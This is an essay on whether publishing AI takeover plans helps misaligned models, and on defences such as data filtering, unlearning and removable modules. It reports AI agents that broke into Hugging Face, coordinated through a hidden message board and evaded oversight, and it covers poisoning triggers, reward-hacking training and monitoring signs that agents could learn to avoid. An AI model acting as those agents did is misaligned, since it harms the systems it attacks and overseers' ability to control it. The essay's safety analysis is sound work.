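An experiment with a large amount of added text supports the objection as it applies to motives. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on about 550 billion fragments of text each. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 51% for a model whose training text also included artificial documents about AIs behaving badly in similar situations, which made up about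 1% of the total.

That 1% was several hundred thousand times the length of a 6,000-word scenario, but it raised the rate by only six percentage points. It made no difference on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. One more story about a sinister AI would be very unlikely to have a measurable effect.

The AI Futures Project mentions an exception. If its forecast turned out to be eerily accurate, an AI might identify with the AI in that story rather than with the Terminator. The project doesn't expect to be that accurate, but the exception applies more strongly to plans, because a plan has to be accurate to be useful.

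### How often a model has to see a fact

A model is more likely to state a fact correctly if many of its training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The large model BLOOM correctly answered roughly a quarter of the questions with about ten such documents, and more than half of those with about ten thousand.

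The wording matters as well as the number. Search Engine Journal's *It Knew Every Word* describes an experiment in which researchers trained small models on biographies of fictional people, then taught them to answer questions about some of those people and tested them on the rest. A model could predict the text of a biography extremely well and still struggle to answer where the person worked. In the original paper, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models answered such questions much better if the training text told each biography several times in different words.

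The drop-in-the-ocean objection, that one document is too small a part of the training data to matter, is weaker for famous plans. Summaries, arguments and retellings make a fact usable to a model, and a much-discussed scenario has plenty of them. A model that trained once on an ignored forum post, with no retellings, might retain very little of it. Someone who publishes a new plan can't know in advance whether it will be widely discussed or ignored.

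Some evidence suggests that a small set of documents can affect a model even when it makes up a tiny share of the training text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to training data to plant a hidden behaviour. Their documents taught models to produce gibberish after a particular rare phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million parameters and for models with 13 billion, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text. If the effect had depended on the documents' share of the training text, the larger models would have needed far more of them.

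### Habits, facts and planted triggers

An attacker can plant a trigger with 250 documents, but billions of fragments about misbehaving AIs barely changed a model's choices. The difference is probably due to how much other training text counteracts them. The attacker's phrase is rare, and no other text shows the model what should follow it, so nothing counteracts the poisoned documents. A model learns a habit such as honesty from a vast amount of text about people and machines behaving well and badly, so a new document changes that habit only slightly.

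A fact lies somewhere between the two. Little or no other text contradicts a claim about where an obscure person works, but people can ask about it in many ways, so the model has to learn more than a fixed response to a fixed phrase.

Like an obscure fact, a new takeover plan has little competition. But it is harder to use than most facts, because no question prompts the model to recall it. A planted trigger avoids this difficulty because the attacker chooses the cue and repeats it in every document. Writers of takeover plans don't do this, so the figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many retellings a plan would need.

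Models sometimes apply technical knowledge to their own situation. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO, a published training method it presumably learned about from public papers, reinforces different behaviours. Applying this kind of knowledge is still much easier than recalling a strategy, since a model in training has an obvious reason to think about training methods.

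### What the experiments on motives leave untested

Anthropic researchers trained Claude on invented documents about reward hacking, an experiment sometimes taken as proof that published text gives AI ideas. *Consider keeping your threat models private* points out that the documents contained no examples of an AI cheating on a task, only general statements such as that Claude often reward-hacks. Training on them still changed how the model behaved. A model can therefore learn a description in one setting and act on it in another, which it would also have to do to use a takeover plan.

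But the documents gave the model no method that it lacked. They made it more inclined to cheat, and it found the cheats itself.

Tice and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation. In one of their questions, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The question describes both options, so a model can pick the misaligned one without having thought of it itself. To test the idea effect, researchers would have to leave the options out and see whether the model came up with one it had seen only in training.

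The researchers also trained a model on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. This reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AIs, without filtering the rest of the text, reduced it to 9%. After post-training, when the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

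After the same post-training, the model that had seen extra examples of misbehaviour did slightly better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. There is no reason to expect the same of plans, because a model may still know a plan after it has learned to refuse to carry it out.

O'Brien, a co-author, says that adding good examples worked so much better than filtering that the team didn't make filtering a central recommendation. His impression is that Anthropic has also found good examples helpful.

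Habits can also be hard to filter out. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. Much of the cause was the older model that had written Gemini's example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. Traces of the habit evidently remained in examples that looked harmless. A specific fact should be easier to remove, because a text generally has to state the fact, or something close to it, to teach it.

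### Removing a subject before training

Developers could try to make a model forget dangerous information it has learned, but this process, called unlearning, often only hides the information. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026) reports on work by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined 23 public models that were supposed to have unlearned information useful for cyberattacks. On a standard multiple-choice test of 1,987 questions, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

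Data filtering avoids this problem by keeping the information out from the start. The best way to test it is to train two models from scratch that differ only in their training text. This is expensive, so most experiments have used models far smaller than the leading ones.

*Deep Ignorance* reports one of the largest of these experiments, which O'Brien led in 2025 with researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on unfiltered text and others on text with material relevant to biological weapons removed. They report that the filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology, with no notable loss of general knowledge.

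The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on 300 million fragments of documents about the missing subject, as someone who wanted to misuse a downloaded model might. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic describe removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They call this a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge because the model's small margin above chance shrank by about a third. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop.

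This result may be modest partly because the unfiltered model already scored close to chance. Chen and colleagues also chose a filter setting that did no significant harm to the model's other abilities. A stricter setting would remove more but might damage the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues' attempts to build a classifier, a program that scores each document for harmfulness, show how hard it can be to recognise the right text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial examples but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller specialised model did almost as well and could scan everything. When they had Sonnet check the documents that the small model flagged, the resulting filter failed completely, and the trained model ended up slightly better at the harmful questions. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from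 the artificial ones. A filter for takeover plans might likewise fail on a plan unlike any its designers had imagined.

### Filtering parts of a document

A dangerous passage can appear in an otherwise harmless document. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English text, but a few French phrases remained in the documents, and researchers could still get basic French out of the model. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the dangerous passages or remove a lot of useful text with them.

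In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering out only the unwanted fragments of training text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, which is closely related. A classifier labelled each fragment as medical or not. One version kept the medical fragments in the text but didn't train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

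The trained models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The effect of filtering was measured by how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, replacing individual fragments had the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing whole documents.

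The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores in biology and other subjects did not drop noticeably. Models trained with fragment-level filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model when writing their own answers to common health questions.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective at holding back the learning of medicine as the models grew. That is encouraging, since the usual fear is that bigger models will make up for any gap in their training text. But the largest of these models is tiny compared with the leading ones and can do very little reasoning of its own, so the trend doesn't show whether a model that solves famous open problems would work out the missing material for itself.

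### How easily filtering comes undone

Later work suggests that a filtered model can catch up quickly once it sees the missing material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text of models with up to about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical articles. Their largest filtered model, initially trained on about 20 billion text fragments, needed only about 100,000 more, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one.

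Glarou and Jaggi made this much harder by adding a step to pretraining. At regular intervals, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The number of fragments the largest model needed to catch up increased 20-fold, to about 2.1 million, while filtering individual fragments only doubled it.

These numbers look very different from the 300 million fragments that O'Brien's models withstood, perhaps partly because the two teams measured different things. O'Brien's team tested whether models could answer questions about the subject. The other team measured how well models predicted medical articles, which can improve as a model picks up the articles' vocabulary and style.

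Filtering was even less durable in models of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion parameters. The filtered models did meaningfully worse on viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the models' performance. For the largest model, this cost about $80 in computing.

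A person who downloads a model and fine-tunes it poses a different danger from a system whose goal is to take over, because the developer of that system controls its training. The developer's filtering has to cover every stage of that training. If a takeover plan is kept out of the pretraining data but appears in documents used later for fine-tuning, the model may still learn it.

### From a whole subject to a single plan

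Filtering out one takeover plan removes much less related information than filtering out medicine. Rathi and Radford removed nearly all the medical text from their models' training data, so the models had little from which to reconstruct what was missing. A model trained without one particular takeover plan still learns about computer security, politics, business and the other subjects the plan draws on. Filtering therefore prevents the model from recalling the plan but does little to stop it from coming up with it independently.

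Soon after O'Brien's team published its results, a commenter objected to him that a model that has never read about bombs might still work out how to build one if a person asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. The commenter said the only sure way to prevent this would be to remove the model's knowledge of physics and chemistry or damage its ability to reason. He or she conceded that language models had so far been bad at this kind of innovation, but didn't expect that to protect anyone from cleverer ones. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have made the objection much stronger.

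*Position* (2026) calls for limits on what models can do as well as training in how they should behave. It lists two open problems that apply to a plan that joins familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. The first is that much knowledge has both good and bad uses, and the second is that models can combine harmless pieces into something that none of the pieces contained.

But a developer may not need to identify takeover plans one by one. Tice and colleagues' list of terms for AI and hostile machines flagged 9.3% of their pretraining text. A filter that broad should catch most takeover plans, since it is hard to describe an AI takeover without mentioning AI. It would also remove a lot of useful text, and a member of the team says in a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* that they don't expect to recommend it. It would still miss facts about a company's or government's defences in documents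 unrelated to AI.

Companies that release their models for anyone to download have begun to use filtering, with uncertain results. O'Brien says that the Chinese company Moonshot has described filtering the training data of a recent Kimi model to limit its hacking ability, but he considers the results weak on the company's own tests. He also says it is hard to reconcile the encouraging results from his team and Anthropic with negative ones from OpenAI.

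### Removing text about evading control

Chen and colleagues suggested that developers could filter out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people, sabotage work or cheat in training. This use of filtering is much closer to withholding a takeover plan. They thought it might make models less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it, so it would address both the idea effect and the motive effect.

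In November 2026, Cam Tice proposed removing information about particular training tasks, tests and methods of oversight from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. A model that knows these details can reason about what its developers want to see instead of doing the task, which makes its failures harder to catch. Tice thinks the filtering is technically feasible but says the case for it rests heavily on intuition, and that Geodesic is still running experiments.

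O'Brien had hoped to find out how much discussion of AI safety ordinary training data contains, and how a model's behaviour changes without it. He and researchers at Geodesic and Redwood Research have since pretrained language models with and without text that could help an AI subvert its developers' control, including text about defences against subversion. The models trained without this text knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

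This experiment is the most direct evidence so far that filtering could reduce the idea effect, because it removed text about strategies that an AI might use against people, while the others removed biology or medicine. It also shows that text about subverting AI systems can be separated from ordinary machine learning research, even though the two overlap so heavily that a filter might easily have damaged both.

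The result covers only what the models know, and a takeover attempt would require more than knowledge. A model could do badly on questions about subversion and still find a way past a monitor by trial and error, as the agents at OpenAI did when they regained access to the internet within a day of losing their notes. It could also know the answers and never think to use them. To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers would need to give both models the same opportunity to evade control, without suggesting a method, and see which did better. Both models would also have to be capable enough to have a realistic chance of success.

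### Plans that a model finds for itself

Filtering only controls what a model learns in training. O'Brien's team found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in context, for example through a search tool.

They also tested circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with a forbidden subject. This helped protect against information supplied in context, which filtering couldn't do. But none of the defences they tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning on the subject with supplying information in context.

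In 2025, the team didn't consider this a serious weakness. They argued in a footnote that a person with a search tool could look up the information directly, so the model would add little. O'Brien now thinks that argument reflected the chatbots of the time. He knows how to write code, yet he gets enormous help from Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. An agent that can act on what it reads is much more useful than a model that only repeats it. He also worries that developers are treating filtering as a robust solution, and doubts that even aggressive filtering will keep working as models improve.

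A system that wanted to take over could search for a published plan itself and act on what it found. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something similar when they looked up the paper and code behind their test. They could do this even if neither had been in their training data.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of learning a published plan well enough in training to recall it and, if it doesn't, a 30% chance of finding it online. The chance that the text supplies the idea, *r* in the earlier formula, is then 58%. A perfect filter on the training data would reduce *r* only to 30%. For a model without web access that receives no other documents about the plan, the same filter would reduce *r* to zero.

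An agent that searches for a takeover plan leaves more evidence than one that remembers it from training. A developer can record every query the agent makes and every page it opens, and a search for ways to seize power would look suspicious. Also, when one copy of a model finds a plan online, the other copies don't have it at first. Developers who monitor their agents closely therefore gain something from keeping takeover plans out of training data, even if the plans stay on the web.

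An agent can also come across a plan without looking for one. Companies use agents to summarise the news, review research and prepare for threats from AI, and any of these jobs could lead an agent to a page that describes a takeover. To prevent this, a developer would have to filter what the agent reads as well as its training data, but an agent used to study takeover plans has to read them.

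## Which ideas might be worth withholding, and what that costs

If nobody posts a plan, it stays out of every company's training data and every agent's search results, which no developer's filter can achieve. But withholding only works before a plan is published, and most of what anyone could say about AI takeover is already public.

### Ideas that silence can't affect

Silence about general points, such as the usefulness of resources, would achieve nothing, because almost any capable planner would think of them.

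Widely discussed plans also can't be withdrawn. Transformer predicts that dealing with stories about rogue AI will fall mostly to companies, because nobody could remove the thousands or perhaps millions of texts already online.

The ideas that might be worth withholding are new, specific and hard to reach. The Effective Altruism Forum post that suggested keeping new threat models private gives a reason to expect more of them. As AI advances, writers can make more realistic assumptions about what systems can do and what defences they will face. The post says a rogue AI that had read today's work on biological threats would be more worrying than one that had read work from the early 2000s.

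### Criteria for withholding

The same post concludes that most discussion of threats can probably stay public. Its author would keep a risk private if nobody has discussed it publicly, if it is far from obvious (for example, because only a specialist would recognise it), or if it would be especially horrific.

Each of these criteria covers too many ideas when used alone. An engineered pandemic would be horrific, but the idea is already well known. A new idea that any planner would reach within minutes has a *d* close to 1. Withholding an idea reduces the idea effect only if the idea is both new and non-obvious. Its severity then determines how much a small added chance of success matters. An author should also ask whether anyone can fix the weakness that the plan exploits.

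Three invented cases show how this works:

- A columnist wants to explain that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from money and computing power. The point is neither new nor hard to reach, so the columnist should publish.
- A novelist wants to write about an AI that tricks two governments into a war. The outcome is horrific, but Clymer's story already includes a war that an AI started with fabricated intelligence. Withholding the novel would keep almost nothing from a model.
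- A retired engineer realises that two public bodies have emergency procedures that are sensible separately but would together give great power to anyone who could trigger both. Nobody has written about this, and few people know both procedures. The engineer should tell the two bodies privately and publish only after they have changed the procedures.

Computer security already has a custom like this for newly discovered flaws. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in software made by the company JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July 2026 and published its technical report on the incident in late August.

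The engineer's decision would be much harder if nobody could fix the weakness, for example, because it came from how people behave in a crisis. A private warning would then achieve less, and leaving out the technical steps might not help, since a capable system could probably work them out from the main idea. The engineer might have to tell defenders which warning signs to watch for and never publish the rest.

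### Four reasons for calm

The forum post also gives four reasons not to worry too much, three of them from Anthropic's experiment with invented documents about reward hacking.

One reason is the amount of text. The larger set of documents contained 150 million text fragments, equivalent to nearly 19,000 scenarios of 6,000 words. Most of the change in behaviour appeared after 59 million fragments, still far more than a few writers could produce about one threat. The post's author also points out that Anthropic's standard later training cancelled the increase in reward hacking, and that documents describing Claude as well behaved reduced it. The remaining reason is that all the important threats may already be public, though the author finds this implausible.

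These reasons should reassure the novelist more than the engineer, because neither later training nor stories about well-behaved AI would remove a fact about emergency procedures from what a model knows. The point about volume partly applies to such facts, but an agent that searches the web needs only one copy.

Withholding is at least possible in a small community. The forum post says that people who study s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) have kept many of their most worrying threat models private. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they can't tell an idea that was kept secret from one that nobody had.

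### How much defenders have to gain

Publishing a plan can lower the overall risk if it helps defenders enough. Take a system that would fail without the idea. Publication makes the system more likely to have the plan, but if defenders read it too, the plan becomes less likely to work. The two effects cancel out when defenders reduce the plan's chance of success by this fraction:

(1 − *d*) × *r* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *r*)

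If *r* is one half and the system's chance of finding the plan unaided, *d*, is 0.9, publication is worthwhile if defenders can then reduce the system's chance of success by more than about 5%. The required reduction rises to a third if *d* is 0.5, and to 82% if *d* is 0.1. An author should therefore be quick to publish an idea that a system would probably find anyway, but publishing one it would probably miss is worthwhile only if it leads to a nearly complete fix. Private warnings can be better than either publication or silence, because defenders can prepare while *r* stays close to zero.

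This calculation leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as better-informed voters. It also assumes that defenders act on what they read.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026, a company's chief executive published a brief takeover scenario in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He considered a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He worried that within 6–12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

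Amodei named an outcome and a familiar tool, botnets, but gave no steps. Criminals have run botnets for decades, so a model would learn almost nothing from this passage that it couldn't easily work out. Defenders learned what kind of attacker to prepare for, how soon it might arrive, and which real event had prompted the warning, none of which they could have learned from a statement that AI might someday be dangerous.

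The botnet scenario also supported specific proposals. Amodei wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The scenario was only part of the reason for these commitments, because Amodei gave equal weight to the growing role of AI in building better AI, but it was the part that news reports picked up. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) told Axios readers that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

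A step-by-step account of the takeover would probably have added little to the public argument. It might have helped network engineers, but Amodei could have sent it to them privately. His essay suggests that writers can often be specific about the danger, the evidence and the timing while keeping the method vague.

### Post-mortems that future models will read

The detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack are a harder case because they describe methods that worked. O'Brien is unsure how much they would help a misaligned model.

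The forum post *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* expresses more alarm. Its author fears that training on anything written as a result of the attack will significantly hamper later safety work, because models will be able to read how people reacted to a warning and plan to avoid detection next time. They will also have an example of a large group of agents working together. The author says only about half of the agents discovered the hidden way of exchanging messages, which suggests a *d* of about one half for each agent in those conditions. A model that had read about the method would know to look for something similar.

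The cutoff would be a drastic remedy. Training would give models no information about events after April 2026, and every developer would have to agree to it, because one company that ignored the cutoff could train a model on everything published since.

In return, defenders learned a lot from the reports. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they worked with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Other companies can test whether the same precaution works for them. OpenAI also disclosed that an alert on 27 June had led its staff to the agents' improvised message board, and that the staff on call had said there was no need to stop the test. This disclosure gives other companies a reason to take such alerts more seriously, and is much less useful to an AI system.

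Some details are useful to both defenders and attackers. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describes a separate post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, with input from nearly 700 corporate security chiefs. The post-mortem lists signs that the intruder was a group of AI agents, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded and filling logs with incoherent text. A security team can look for these signs, but a future agent that has read the list could try to avoid leaving them. The alliance expects that the signs may not apply to later attacks as models improve.

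Comparing two accounts of the same incident shows what a vaguer text leaves out. OpenAI's report covers about two months in 38 pages, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a single week in 91. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had included almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. Reading METR's account made him much more alarmed. If OpenAI's report had been the only one, outsiders would have found it much harder to dispute the company's explanation.

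The details also reached lawmakers. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, who believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies don't have to report such events. He wants to make reporting mandatory. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. A general rule that AI incidents are too dangerous to describe would help companies hide their mistakes.

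### Who loses when people keep quiet

Private channels favour people who already have connections. The forum post on threat models accepts that researchers outside the main organisations would know less about the threats that leading groups take most seriously. It also points out that forums help people pool what they know. A flaw in a plan may be obvious to a banker or a nurse who would never be on the private mailing list. Without their input, the few people who received the plan might spend months preparing for something that wouldn't work.

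Withholding ideas would also make future AI assistants less useful. Raemon, the LessWrong user who expected training text to matter most for early superhuman systems, wants to use such systems to align much more capable ones. In the discussion of TurnTrout's essay, Raemon couldn't see how they would do that without knowing how alignment can fail. A member of Tice's team fears that models trained without text about misalignment would understand AI poorly and give worse advice to researchers, policymakers and the public.

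Hugging Face ran into this problem when it was attacked. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), leading Western models refused to help its staff reconstruct the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used a Chinese model on their own computers to go through more than 17,000 log entries. The Western models had the necessary knowledge, and models that lacked it could be worse for defenders, because a company can lift a restriction for a trusted user much faster than it can retrain a model.

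O'Brien has run into a milder version of the problem in his own safety research. Safeguards in Anthropic's Fable models flag some of his work on making training more efficient, and he doesn't yet know how much this will slow him down.

### Plans that defenders have read

A system that relies on a public plan may be easier to stop, because defenders know its likely next step. They can watch for the early steps and may be able to block a later one. If publication leads to good defences against a plan, a system that copies it could do worse than one that has to improvise.

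The attack on Hugging Face shows that defenders don't always use this advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, described the agents' behaviour as "exactly what has been predicted" and thought LessWrong readers would have dismissed it as too obvious if someone had posted it as fiction. Yet OpenAI's staff saw the message board and let the test continue. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* argues that developers need to practise imagining unlikely failures, as intelligence analysts do, and build this into their tests. Published scenarios could supply material for that practice, but somebody has to turn them into alarms and rules for stopping a test.

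Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues for keeping models ignorant. He told Transformer that a model that hasn't read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to get around them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

Which argument is stronger depends on the text. Defenders can prepare for a general attack plan, so a model that follows it may be predictable. A company learns nothing from a published description of its own monitoring, but that description could help a model avoid the mistakes Westover hopes to catch. The case for keeping defensive details private is therefore stronger than the case for keeping most takeover stories private.

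### Changing the training instead of the conversation

Alex Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, thinks developers should intervene in AI training and writers should keep publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, asked him to add a disclaimer to his essay on self-fulfilling misalignment because he feared that people would use the essay to blame those who warn about AI. Turner at first found the request too defensive, but then added a notice headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He wrote that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would have too little effect to matter, given the trillions of fragments of training text.

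Turner's point about quantity applies well to opinions and stories, the subjects of his essay, but less well to a plan that appears nowhere else. He also accepted that public discussion would have a downside if the effect turned out to be strong and most developers did nothing about it.

Developers can exclude far more material than authors can withhold, because one company can filter millions of existing documents from its training data, while each author controls only their own. Filtering can also make publication safer. In the earlier example, a perfect filter on the training data reduced *r* from 58% to 30% for a model that could search the web. If *d* is 0.5, defenders would then need to reduce the plan's chance of success by 23% instead of 37% for publication to be worthwhile. But an author's silence affects every developer, including those who would never filter.

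*Position* sorts developers' options into three layers: controlling the training data, changing what the model learns from it, and controlling the finished system's inputs and outputs. The layers fail in different ways, so the paper recommends combining them.

Labelling text is a compromise between keeping it and removing it. A developer marks stories about harmful AI as bad and trains the model not to imitate them. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic text, whereas a model can learn from labelled examples to recognise similar unlabelled text. Labelling could reduce the motive effect, but the model would still learn any plan in the labelled text.

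Websites and authors can also make their pages harder to collect. A reader of the forum post on threat models offered to look into changing the software behind LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum so that only logged-in users could see some posts. Authors can mark documents for exclusion with a robots.txt file or a unique string that developers can search for. A commenter on Turner's essay recommended such steps but admitted that none was foolproof. A marker works only if developers respect it, and readers may leave it out when they copy the text.

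### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

A more recent approach lets a model learn a dangerous subject in a part that its developer can remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about viruses, it uses both its general neurons and its virus module to predict the next fragment. But training changes the module more often than the general neurons, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes most of it.

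Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as never training on the subjects, and the model did not readily relearn the knowledge when fine-tuned on dangerous text. GRAM needed one training run to produce the five versions they compared, while filtering would have needed five.

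GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, an ordinary filter treated the unlabelled text as harmless. GRAM left all its modules on for that text, and the relevant module still absorbed much of what the model learned. This could be useful for withholding takeover plans, because no developer will find and label every retelling.

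The method also partly addresses the worry about ignorant assistants. A company could leave a module on AI takeover switched on for staff who test its defences and remove it from agents that do ordinary work. A commenter under a post by O'Brien suggested that removing text about alignment and AI catastrophes might stall an AI that wasn't yet superintelligent, though a superintelligent one could work out a lot without it. A removable module would let a company do this without removing the knowledge from every copy. But the copies that kept the module would be working on the company's defences, where a misaligned system could do the most harm with that knowledge.

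There is reason for caution because Roland and colleagues trained models with at most five billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. As the models grew, removal became more effective relative to an unfiltered model, but larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. In the main test, each subject had about 40 million tokens of text, as much as 5,000 scenarios of 6,000 words each. A module might cover AI takeover as a whole, but there is no evidence that one could isolate a single plan.

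### Which measures survive a web search

Keeping a plan out of a model's training does not stop an agent from reading it online. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | Who acts | Effect on training | Effect on an agent that can search the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not publishing | Author | Works at every company | Works unless the plan leaks |
| Showing posts only to logged-in readers | Website | Stops ordinary crawlers, but not copies | Works until the agent gets an account or finds a copy |
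| Marking a document for exclusion | Author or website | Works at companies that respect the mark | Little or none |
| Filtering training data | Developer | Works for text that the filter catches | None |
| Using a removable module | Developer | Lets the developer delete much of what the model learned | None |
| Checking what the agent reads | Developer | None | Works for pages that the check catches |

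Filtering and modules can still help when an agent has web access. In the LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' paper, someone asked whether these methods would be useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge. One reply was that the developer of a closed model could monitor the information it received and intervene before it gave a dangerous answer. The model would also have to do reading or reasoning that it could otherwise have skipped. Neither advantage is reliable if the developer doesn't monitor that information, or if someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

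Even a plan shared only by email could reach an AI agent. A recipient might ask an AI assistant to summarise the message, or work at a company whose agents can search staff documents. An author who wants to keep a plan from AI systems therefore also has to ask recipients to keep it away from their AI tools.
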